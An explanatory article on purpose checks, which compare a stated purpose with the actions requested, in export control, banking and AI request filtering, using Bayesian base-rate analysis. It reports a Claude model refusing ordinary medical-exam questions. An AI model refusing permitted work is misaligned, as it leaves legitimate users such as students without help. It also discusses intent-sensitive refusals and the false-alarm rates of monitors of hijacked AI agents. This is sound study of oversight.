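# Mismatch between stated purpose and requested actions as a sign of misuse

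## What a purpose check is and how its parts fit together

A purpose check is any procedure that compares a person's stated reason for wanting something with what they then ask for or do. Banks run such checks on payments, employers on the files their staff open, exporters on incoming orders, and AI companies on some of the requests users send to their models. They all look for actions that the stated reason would not lead anyone to expect, because they cannot observe motives directly.

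A standard example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. It is one of the red flags listed in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance to exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that regulates exports of sensitive goods. A red flag is a circumstance in which a seller must or should inquire before going on.

A bakery's order for several sophisticated lasers is suspicious because a business that bakes bread has little obvious use for them. Neither the bakery nor the lasers would be suspicious separately, since factories and hospitals buy lasers all the time, but the combination makes the seller wonder whether the bakery wants them for itself. The fear behind the whole list is "unlawful diversion", meaning that the goods may go on to a user or a country that the buyer has not named. This worry can arise even if the bakery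 has not lied, since it may have said nothing about the lasers.

The *stated purpose* is what a person says they want a service, item or record for, or what a role or contract implies they want it for. Here it is running a bakery. The *requested action* is what the person then asks for or does, here ordering lasers. *Expected actions* are those that someone with the stated purpose would plausibly take, such as ordering flour and ovens. A *mismatch* is a requested action that contradicts the stated purpose or is not explained by it.

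### The four steps

Every purpose check has to obtain a purpose, work out what actions to expect given that purpose, compare them with the requested action, and follow up on any differences.

One way to learn a person's purpose is to ask for it on a form. Often nobody asks, because the person's position implies the answer. For example, a hospital employee who opens a patient's record is presumably doing so to treat the patient or to bill for the treatment. Either way, the purpose alone is weak evidence, because a prepared liar can give a good one. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, had some participants plan to install a virus on a network computer and others plan to install a harmless presentation program. An interviewer stopped them before they acted and asked what they were about to do. Those planning to install the virus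 gave a cover story. Neither human raters nor software found any difference between the groups in how plausible or detailed their answers were. This is a single laboratory study in a field with mixed results, but it gives a reason to examine the person's actions as well as the purpose they give.

Working out what a purpose predicts is the hard part, and most institutions do it by experience. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, tried to define it exactly. On their account an action is *for* a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They model the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It has states $q$, actions $a$, a function $t$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $r(q,a)$ that scores how well an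 action taken in a given state serves the purpose. A strategy $\sigma$ picks one action for each state, and its value from state $q$ onward is

$$V(\sigma,q)=r(q,\sigma(q))+\gamma\sum_{q'}t(q,\sigma(q))(q')\,V(\sigma,q')$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The strategies with the highest value are the best plans for that purpose, and the actions in them are the expected ones. A further condition excludes redundant actions, which a person could drop from the plan at no loss.

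In their worked example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray and forwards the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns and that has a novel technique for reading X-rays. The physician says the referral was for diagnosis, but the auditor suspects profit. If the physician sent the record before taking the X-ray, the referral cannot have served diagnosis, because the practice works only on X-rays. If the X-ray already showed the problem plainly, the referral was redundant. If the technique was the patient's best option, the referral is consistent with diagnosis, but it would be equally consistent with a physician who cared only about the fee.

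So an auditor can rule out treatment as the purpose if no good plan for treatment contains the action, but finding such a plan shows only that treatment is possible. Ruling treatment out also depends on the accuracy of the auditor's model. The formal version assumes that people choose the best available plan and that the auditor knows what that plan is. Real people often choose worse plans, so in practice the auditor has to ask what someone would *plausibly* do.

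The comparison can cover more than the kind of thing requested. BIS lists orders for the wrong quantity, such as enough parts to service a hundred military items in a country known to have two, and orders for the wrong configuration, such as 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts. It also lists buyers who turn down routine installation or training, which a genuine user would normally want.

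A purpose check differs from an accusation because it includes follow-up. In the BIS sequence, an exporter who spots a red flag inquires about it and then reviews all the information again. The sale can go ahead if the answer explains the red flag. Otherwise, the exporter should refrain from the sale or submit the facts to BIS. The inquiry may begin with a question to the buyer, but the reply is still only the buyer's own word. *Verification* means evidence for a stated purpose from a source other than the person who stated it, such as a hospital's confirmation that it ordered the equipment.

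### Explained, unexplained, contradicted

A comparison can come out in three ways, and they differ a good deal in what they suggest about honesty.

When the stated purpose explains the action, a purpose check gives no reason to object, but it does not show that the person has good intentions. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011 with a bomb and firearms, had bought six tons of fertiliser that May through his own agricultural company. Fertiliser can be used in homemade bombs, but farms also use it, and Borrud reported for Deutsche Welle that the supplier described the purchase as "a small, normal order for a standard agricultural producer". A purpose check on that order would have found no mismatch, because Breivik bought exactly what his cover story would lead a supplier to expect.

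The stated purpose may leave the action unexplained, as when the bakery asks to buy lasers. The buyer can be sincere about both the business and the request, and one more fact could reconcile them, so it makes sense for the seller to ask what the lasers are for.

The stated purpose may also contradict the action. In one BIS example, which comes close to a pure contradiction, a customer declares that equipment is not for making advanced computer chips, but that type of equipment is used only or mainly for making them. Something the customer said is probably false, so the problem is more than a missing detail.

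The case of Asher Karni, an electronics trader in Cape Town, contains both an unexplained order and a contradicted one. In 2003 Karni arranged to buy 200 high-speed electrical switches, called triggered spark gaps, from an American manufacturer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005), doctors use them in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. They are therefore *dual-use*, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Karni declared that they were for Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, but Fox News' *Arrest Ties Pakistan to Nuke Black Market* cites experts who said even the largest hospital would need only about half a dozen. Taken alone, the surplus was only unexplained, since a distributor might have been stocking up for several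 hospitals.

Federal agents tracked the first 66 spark gaps through South Africa to Pakistan, which was not the declared user's country. A reporter for PBS's *Underground Market* later showed the paperwork to a urologist at Baragwanath, who said that the devices had never arrived and that nobody there wanted them. This verification showed that the declaration was false, when the order alone had only seemed odd. However, an anonymous informant exposed the scheme, not the oversized order, and agents were watching before the goods left the United States.

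Research on memory offers a loose parallel for treating gaps and contradictions differently. Dianiska and Meissner (2023), in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, describe an earlier experiment in which people recalled the same event twice. Details added the second time were accurate in 87% of cases, and details left out the second time were accurate in 93%. Where the two accounts contradicted each other, accuracy fell to 49%. These figures measure error about past events, not deceit about plans, but in both settings an honest person who corrects a mistake will also produce a contradiction. A contradiction suggests a lie, unlike the other two results, but it can still have an innocent cause.

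### Content filters, anomaly detection and identity checks

Institutions often run purpose checks alongside other controls, and it is easy to confuse them.

A content filter asks whether a request is dangerous whoever makes it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI moved its models towards this approach. An earlier model, o3, had answered a dry technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, then refused a blunter question that sought the same information. Its behaviour hung on what the wording implied about intent. The newer training asks mainly whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and GPT-5, trained this way, withheld the figures even from the dry version. A good cover story gains a liar little under such a rule. It gains an honest fireworks technician equally little.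 (The rule is not wholly blind to purpose: the model should still refuse anyone who announces a wish to blow up a building.)

The topic of a dual-use request is not enough to show whether the request is misuse. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Human annotators judged that the versions shared a topic in every case they checked, and they almost always accepted the intent labels. Anthropic's usage policy also separates requests that share a topic. It forbids creating malware but permits security testing on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. The same attack code can therefore be allowed or forbidden, depending on facts that are not in the code.

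The two controls also make different mistakes. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model refused ordinary medical-exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and physiology. Anthropic runs a filter for dangerous biology and chemistry on that model, though the evaluation could not establish that the filter caused the refusals. A purpose check would not have flagged a medical student who asked those questions, because they fit the student's stated purpose.

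Anomaly detection checks whether an action is unusual for this person or group. Several BIS red flags are of this type, such as an abnormal shipping route, or cash payment for a very expensive item when the terms of sale call for financing. These depart from normal practice whatever the buyer says the item is for. Anomaly detection and a purpose check can give opposite results. A clerk who has looked up the neighbours' records every Friday for ten years is doing nothing unusual for that clerk, yet no part of the job explains the lookups. When a firm opens its first foreign branch, its stated purpose explains the resulting payments, even though they are unlike any it has made before.

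An identity check asks who someone is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in NIST's *Glossary*, defines identity proofing as the processes that collect and confirm information about a person "to establish assurance in the subject's claimed identity". The bakery could pass with ease: it may have a shopfront, a tax number and an owner with a valid passport, and the lasers would be as puzzling as before. Karni, too, owned a real electronics company. (NIST uses "verification" for confirming that identity evidence belongs to the person who presents it, a narrower sense than the one here.)

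### Innocent causes of a mismatch

A *false positive*, or false alarm, is a legitimate user or action that the check flags. How many of them a check produces for each real case depends partly on how rare misuse is to begin with. They have several ordinary causes:

- The statement was vague or has gone out of date. A company that registered as a bakery may since have started making packaging.
- The plan changed. Someone borrows money for a new kitchen, the roof starts to leak, and the money goes to a roofer.
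- The person has a second purpose. Tschantz and colleagues point out that most people pursue several purposes at once and choose plans that serve as many as possible, which makes it hard to assign any single action to one of them. The second purpose may be harmless, or it may be the physician's fee.
- The method is unusual. A check built around the best or commonest way to do a job will flag the person who does it another way.
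- The person wants privacy. BIS counts reluctance to discuss end use as a red flag, but an inventor guarding a trade secret is reluctant as well, and a patient may say that a question about an embarrassing illness is for a friend.
- The observer does not know the trade.

The bakery illustrates the last of these. *Laser Method Approved to Test Bread Volume* (2014) reports that in December 2014 an international association of cereal chemists approved a laser method for measuring the volume of loaves. The older method, which measures the seeds a loaf displaces, is slow and works poorly on sticky or creased products. The instrument's maker was offering the laser version to commercial bakeries. This would not explain why a small bakery wants several sophisticated lasers, so the red flag is still fair. But a seller who had never heard of bread-volume measurement would underestimate the chance of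 an honest answer.

Expectations about what a business needs also go out of date. BIS's *Red Flag Indicators*, a checklist archived in February 2013, lists the same small bakery ordering "sophisticated computers" as a warning sign. A bakery that takes orders online and runs its ovens from software now has an obvious use for computers that would once have seemed extravagant.

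## How much a mismatch proves

Honest people produce mismatches too, so the strength of a mismatch as evidence depends on how much more often misusers produce one. It also depends on how common misuse was to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

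$$\underbrace{\frac{P(M\mid F)}{P(\neg M\mid F)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(F\mid M)}{P(F\mid \neg M)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Here $M$ means that a case is misuse, $\neg M$ that it is legitimate, and $F$ that the check flags it. The vertical bar means "given". The *prior odds* are the odds of misuse before anyone runs the check, and they follow from the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are misuse. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the check is to flag a misuse case than a legitimate one. The *posterior odds* are the odds of misuse after the check flags the case.

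An action can be very strange and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. One of the BIS red flags is an order for 120-volt equipment going to a country that runs on 220 volts. Few honest buyers place such orders, but if smugglers placed them just as rarely, an order like this would not be evidence of smuggling.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

A hypothetical online service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are misuse. Its purpose check flags 80% of the misuse sessions and 1% of the legitimate ones.

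| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Even with a likelihood ratio of 80, most flagged cases are legitimate, because the prior odds of misuse are only about 1 to 10,000. The posterior odds are about 80 to 10,000, so the *precision*, meaning the share of flagged cases that are misuse, is about 0.8%. A reviewer would go through about 125 legitimate sessions for every one that was misuse.

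Most people expect a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic account of this mistake in computer security. Its first example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then supposes a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, about 20 of which are traces of intrusions. For two-thirds of a detector's alarms to be real, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records, even if it caught every intrusion. The false-alarm rate therefore limits the share of alarms that are real, and catching more of the intrusions makes little difference to that share.

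The invented service has the same problem. If its check caught all 100 cases of misuse, precision would rise only to 1%. Lowering its *false-positive rate*, the share of legitimate sessions it flags, would help more. If the check still caught 80 cases but that rate fell from 1% to 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alarms and precision would be about 14%. For half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. In practice, a stricter definition of a mismatch also tends to let more misuse through. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports that, among AI systems that watch for misbehaviour, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

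Precision also improves if the institution runs the check where misuse is more common. In a group where 1 session in 100 is misuse, the same check's precision would be about 45%. An exporter could get some of this benefit by asking its questions only about goods that smugglers want. But institutions seldom know their base rate, because nobody can count the misuse that goes unnoticed. If the invented service had only 10 cases of misuse instead of 100, precision would be 0.08%.

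Test results can hide all this. On a test set that was half misuse, the invented check would have a precision of almost 99%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has diverted from the user's task. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. When they calculated the results for a more realistic attack rate of 2%, one detector that ranked cases well had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

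### Where the false alarms fall

A false-positive rate is an average, and the rate for some people can be far higher. Suppose that 2% of the legitimate sessions, about 20,000, come from people with unusual needs, and that the check flags 20% of those sessions. That makes about 4,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. The rate for everyone else is about 0.6%, so the check flags people with unusual needs about 33 times as often.

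Some concentration of this kind is hard to avoid because people with unusual needs produce mismatches more often. A flag is also weaker evidence of misuse among them. If misuse is as rare in this group as elsewhere, and the check catches 80% of it, the likelihood ratio for the group is only 4, and about 1 flag in 2,500 is correct. A reviewer who gives every flag the same weight will overestimate the evidence against the people flagged most often.

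Repeated use widens the gap. If someone with unusual needs had an independent 20% chance of being flagged in each session, they would have an 89% chance of at least one flag in ten sessions, compared with about 6% for an ordinary user. Real sessions would not be independent, since a person whose work keeps requiring the same odd request might set off the check nearly every time.

The tests of hijacked agents included "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Precision measured in one group of users may therefore not hold for another, even if misuse is equally common in both.

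### What happens when misusers adapt

These calculations assume that misusers behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking, but misusers can learn which purposes get through. Suppose that the misusers of the invented service learn to state a purpose that fits their requests, so that the check flags only 10% of these misusers. The likelihood ratio falls from 80 to 10. The check now raises 10 true alarms instead of 80, but still about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.1%.

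Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that carry no direct expense or penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot verify. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when a listener can learn from such statements. In their example, a company wants to give a worker, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

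A request for access usually resembles the case in which Sally always wants the better-paid job. A researcher and an impostor both want the institution to say yes, so both will give whatever purpose gets that answer. Wolitzky (2024) states the general result in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course: if the speaker always wants the same one of two decisions, the listener learns nothing from cheap talk in any stable pattern of behaviour. The researcher's statement is still true, but the institution cannot tell it from the impostor's.

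An unverified statement is more informative when the speaker has less to gain by lying. Someone who says whether they want a beginner's or an expert's explanation has little reason to lie if the answer only affects how well the explanation suits them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's may still report the truth roughly, though not exactly. Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. An unverified purpose can therefore still help catch misusers who are careless or dislike lying, but it becomes less useful as the reward for a convincing answer grows.

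A costly signal can work where talk fails, but only if it costs more for the people it is meant to screen out. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) gives an example with two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting this education costs the less productive workers $y^*$ and the more productive ones $y^*/2$. The extra pay is worth 1, so the less productive workers won't get the education if $y^*$ is above 1, and the more productive ones will if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. Below 1, everyone would meet the requirement and the employer would learn nothing.

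An application fee is a poor signal of a legitimate purpose by this standard, because an impostor pays the same as a researcher and may expect to gain more. Confirmation from a university's safety office is a better signal, because a researcher who works there can get it with an email, while an impostor has to forge it or deceive the office.

A detailed written purpose may once have been hard to fake too, since an outsider would have needed time and knowledge to write one. Language models have made such writing easy, and evidence from hiring suggests that this makes it a weaker signal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, a substantially more tailored application (by one standard deviation) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring also predicted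 whether the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the AI writing tool that the same platform launched in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that workers had written without the tool, because employers could not tell which those were. Employers gave more weight to work histories instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers. A cover letter is not a statement of purpose, and most of these applicants were presumably not trying to deceive anyone. But statements of purpose would lose value in the same way, because honest people get less credit for a convincing account once anyone can produce one.

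An institution can preserve some of the value of a statement by relying on it less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision-maker who sees only

$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma$$

where $\eta$ is what the person would have done with nothing at stake, $\beta$ is the weight that the decision-maker gives to $x$, $\gamma$ is the person's skill at gaming the system, and $m$ is how easy the data are to manipulate. A larger $\beta$ gives skilled gamers more reason to inflate $x$, which makes $x$ a worse guide to $\eta$. In one illustration, a decision-maker who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data settles on 0.7 but would decide more accurately by committing to 0.6. This takes discipline, because people would then game the system less and the data would seem to justify a weight of 0.75. The model deals with a numerical score, so it supports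 giving a stated purpose modest weight without showing how much.

### When a mismatch justifies action

Whether to act on a flag depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $c$ be the cost of acting against a legitimate user, $L$ the loss from letting misuse through, and $p$ the probability of misuse. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pL$. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

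$$pL>(1-p)c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+L}$$

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with $B$ in place of $L$ and $H$ in place of $c$.

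Suppose that missed misuse costs the invented service's victims $10,000 on average, and that a ban costs a legitimate user $500. A ban is then worth it only if the chance of misuse is above 500/10,500, or about 4.8%. A user flagged by the original check has only a 0.8% chance of misusing the service. Banning every flagged user would cost legitimate users about $5 million and prevent $800,000 of losses.

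Asking a question costs much less than a ban. Suppose it takes $1 of a legitimate user's time and stops only one misuser in ten, because the others have an answer ready. It then prevents an average loss of $1,000 per misuser, and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Asking every flagged user would cost about $10,000 and prevent $80,000 of losses, so the flag easily justifies a question even though it doesn't justify a ban. If misusers adapt and the check flags only 10 of them, asking just breaks even.

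Medicine has a similar middle course. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease: a doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test in between. When checking a user's stated purpose, the equivalent of ordering a test is asking the user or, better, seeking verification.

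The formula also shows that a purpose check is useful only when the ratio of $L$ to $c$ is within a certain range, because outside it a flag doesn't change the decision. With the original figures, banning flagged users is worthwhile only if $L$ is at least 125 times $c$. If $L$ is more than about 49,500 times $c$, even unflagged sessions are worth blocking, and the service might do better with a content filter. After misusers adapt, the range narrows to between about 1,000 and 11,000.

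One objection is that this reasoning adds up costs that fall on different people. The banned user bears $c$, while victims elsewhere bear most of $L$. A company that counts only the lost subscription as $c$ will ban people too readily. The arithmetic can also justify measures that many would think unfair. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the 14% precision is well above the 4.8% threshold, yet a ban would still hit about 500 legitimate sessions to stop 80 cases of misuse. Anyone who thinks it especially wrong to punish an innocent person would have to set $c$ above $500, or limit bans in a way that does not depend on this calculation.

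### Matching purposes and second signals

If the check raises no flag, the user is very probably legitimate, but mainly because almost all users are. In the original example, the chance of misuse falls from 1 in 10,000 before the check to about 1 in 49,500 after a session passes it. If misusers have adapted to the check, the chance falls only to about 1 in 11,000, and 90 of the 100 cases of misuse pass. Axelsson similarly notes that when intrusions are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however few intrusions the system detects.

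A matching purpose should not outweigh other evidence. Suppose the chance of misuse is 10% after a tip-off. If the person's stated purpose fits the request, but misusers have learnt to state purposes that fit, the chance falls only to about 9%.

Further signals can make a weak flag much stronger. Suppose the invented service adds a signal that appears in 40% of misuse and 2% of legitimate sessions, a likelihood ratio of 20. If the two signals are independent, their ratios multiply to 1,600. Both appear in 32 cases of misuse and about 200 legitimate sessions, so flagging only sessions with both raises precision from 0.8% to about 14%.

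The two signals are independent if legitimate users who trigger one are no more likely than other legitimate users to trigger the other, and the same is true of misusers. Signals often aren't independent, because one innocent fact can cause several of them. For example, an inventor with a trade secret may order strange parts, refuse to discuss what they are for and ask for discreet delivery. If 30% of the legitimate sessions that the first check flags also show the second signal, there are about 3,000 false alarms and 32 true ones. Precision is then about 1%, hardly better than with one signal.

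Asking the same person a second question is a weak check because a prepared liar can keep the story consistent. Calling the hospital that supposedly ordered the equipment is more useful, provided the exporter finds the phone number independently.

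## How banks and lenders compare transactions with the declared purpose

US banks must check the purpose of every account they open. The Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule, issued in 2016 by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), requires them to understand "the nature and purpose of customer relationships", create a risk profile for each customer, and monitor accounts for suspicious transactions. The rule is meant to combat terrorist financing and money laundering. Money launderers pass criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until the money looks legitimate.

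### From opening an account to filing a report

Many customers never have to state their purpose. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a bank needs no extra paperwork to know why someone rents a safe deposit box, and for other low-risk customers the type of account can be enough to show its purpose. The rule also doesn't require banks to ask every customer what activity to expect.

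Banks ask riskier customers more questions. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank supervisors set common standards, publishes a manual for examiners. Its chapter on due diligence, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, suggests that a bank might ask a riskier business for its financial statements and the names of its main customers and suppliers, and ask how much cash it handles and whether it expects payments from abroad.

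The bank uses what it has learnt to set a baseline of expected actions, such as how often the customer will send wire transfers or how many deposits they will make in a normal month. Software compares payments with that baseline and raises an alert when they differ from it. The same software usually runs other rules that have little to do with purpose. One checks for "structuring", which means splitting up cash deposits so that none exceeds $10,000, the amount above which a bank must report them.

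An analyst then reviews the alert. Under an older FFIEC procedure, examiners compare a person's activity with their occupation and sources of wealth, and a business's activity with its type, size, location and target market. If the bank's records do not resolve the alert, someone may contact the customer. If the customer gives a good explanation, the bank can close the alert and correct the customer's profile at the same time. According to FFIEC, activity that does not fit the bank's understanding of the account is a common indication that the customer's risk profile has changed, so the bank may need to update its records even when nobody has done anything wrong.

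If the bank gets no good answer, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. US regulations come close to defining a mismatch when they require banks to report, among other things, a transaction of at least $5,000 that is not the sort the bank would normally expect from that customer and for which, after examining the facts, it knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank may not tell the customer about the report. The bank is reporting a suspicion to investigators, not establishing a crime, though it may also close the account.

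FinCEN and the banks disagree about how much time all this takes. FinCEN has estimated that a SAR takes about 1.98 hours. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* reports that a 2024 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, put the average at 21.41 hours. Banks have an interest in a high figure, but the institute objected that FinCEN's estimate left out reviewing alerts and turning them into cases.

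FinCEN revised several parts of this system in 2026 but left the purpose check largely unchanged. In February it stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. In April it proposed what its *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls a fundamental reform of anti-money-laundering programmes. The law firm Orrick concluded in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) that the duty of ongoing due diligence would stay the same in substance.

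A narrower proposal followed on November 17, with comments due by January 19, 2027. The proposal would write the February change into the rule and confirm that banks may ask about the owners' immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors warrant it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Those questions concern who is behind an account, so the answers would rarely help a bank judge whether a payment fits the account's purpose.

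### A café that starts to receive foreign transfers

Suppose a café with 20 seats opens a business account. The owner tells the bank to expect about $40,000 a month in card payments and $8,000 in cash, with money going out for rent, wages and supplies, and mentions no foreign business. For eight months the account's activity matches this description. Then a trading company abroad sends three transfers of $45,000 each within two weeks, which together come to nearly three times what the café takes in a month.

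The declared purpose neither explains nor contradicts these transfers. Several other explanations would account for them, and the bank would expect different account activity next under each one.

| Possible explanation | What the account should show next | Evidence that does not come from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A relative abroad is lending money for a second branch | Payments to a builder, a landlord and an equipment supplier | The new landlord confirms the lease |
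| The café now sells roasted coffee to a foreign chain | Larger purchases of raw beans, and freight bills | Customs and shipping records |
| The owner has sold an inherited flat | A transfer to savings, or the repayment of a debt | A land registry entry for the sale |
| The owner is letting someone else use the account for a fee | Most of the money leaves within days for people unconnected with the café | The bank that receives the money has its own suspicions |
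| Fraudsters tricked a foreign company into paying a false invoice | The same quick departure | The sender's bank asks for the money back |

The analyst cannot choose between these by looking at the size of the transfers, since all five produce the same three payments. Where the money goes afterwards is more informative, though a builder may want a large deposit in the first week. Documents are of limited help. A launderer can bring money into a business by "lending" it through a company abroad, and can produce a proper loan agreement because the launderer controls both sides of the loan.

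An honest explanation may also be incomplete. If the owner says the money is a loan from a cousin, the analyst should still ask why a trading company sent it. The cousin may own the company. Or the cousin's country may limit how much people can send abroad, and the cousin paid the company to get around the limit. In that case, the transfer might be illegal even though the owner told the truth about its purpose.

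A launderer who plans ahead would avoid the alert by telling the bank at the outset that the café takes a lot of cash. Monthly cash deposits of $90,000 would then match the declaration, and the bank could catch the launderer only by asking whether the declaration is plausible. At $9 a customer, the café would have to serve 10,000 people a month, or more than 330 a day. A takeaway counter beside a railway station might serve that many, but a 20-seat café on a quiet street would not, which is why the examiners' procedure mentions size and location as well as the type of business.

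Judging whether a transaction fits a business requires knowledge of the trade, and some official red flags are a poor substitute for it. Under the heading of activity inconsistent with the customer's business, FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"* (2014) includes an item about funds from a business whose owners share the same national origin. The owners' origin has no bearing on whether a payment fits their business, so this item does not check purpose. It may even flag customers who have a better innocent explanation for a foreign transfer, since a family that has emigrated is more likely than its neighbours to have relatives abroad who would lend it money.

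### How many alerts lead anywhere

Writers on money laundering often say that about 95% of alerts are false. Retail Banker International calls the figure an estimate. Keith Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a fraud-detection company's website, gives a range of 90 to 95% and credits it to a report by the accounting firm PwC. No primary source that describes its sample and method has been found for either figure.

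The closest thing to a measurement is in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, which uses 2017 figures from 19 of the institute's member banks. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. This ratio suggests that analysts close most alerts without a report, but it doesn't confirm the 95% because it doesn't track the outcome of each alert. Several alerts can end up in one SAR, and a cashier's suspicion can lead to a SAR without any alert.

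A larger problem with the word "false" is that analysts close an alert when they find insufficient reason to report it, which doesn't establish that the customer is innocent. A launderer with a convincing loan agreement can have an alert closed too. A filed report doesn't establish guilt either. The 95% is therefore the share of alerts that analysts close without filing a report. It bears on precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate customers who are flagged, and it could still be quite low in a bank with millions of customers.

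Among the surveyed banks that kept records, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its SARs. If that rate held for all 640,000 SARs, investigators would have followed up about 25,600, or one for every 625 alerts. This estimate is rough, because a median rate may not hold for the total and investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. Follow-up was also rare among the roughly 2.36 million customers whom the banks rated "high risk". At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3% drew a follow-up inquiry.

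None of these figures is specific to purpose checks. At banks that recorded the type of alert, 18% of alerts concerned structuring, but the survey does not show how many of the rest arose because a payment did not fit a customer's declared business. Such alerts might be better or worse than average.

Official figures look far more favourable, mainly because they start with investigations and then look for related reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law that requires both SARs and automatic reports on large cash transactions. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched these reports in 94% of their cases. In 79.7% of the cases they opened, a SAR named the main subject. Investigations linked to a SAR or a cash report made up 38.8% of active investigations in the FBI's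 programme on complex financial crime and 47.6% in its programme on organised drug crime.

This kind of link may mean that the report started the investigation, or only that an investigator looked up the name of someone already under suspicion. IRS (2026) figures distinguish the two, showing that 11.7% of the agency's criminal investigations originated in a report. FinCEN adds that 89.3% of those began with a SAR, so SARs started about one investigation in ten. That is a real contribution to catching tax criminals and launderers, but the figures don't show how many SARs banks had to file to start those investigations.

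Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs that year. About 20,000 SARs concerned subjects of the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, equal to 0.4% of the total. The share that is ever useful is higher by an unknown amount, because other agencies also use the reports and a report may prove useful years later.

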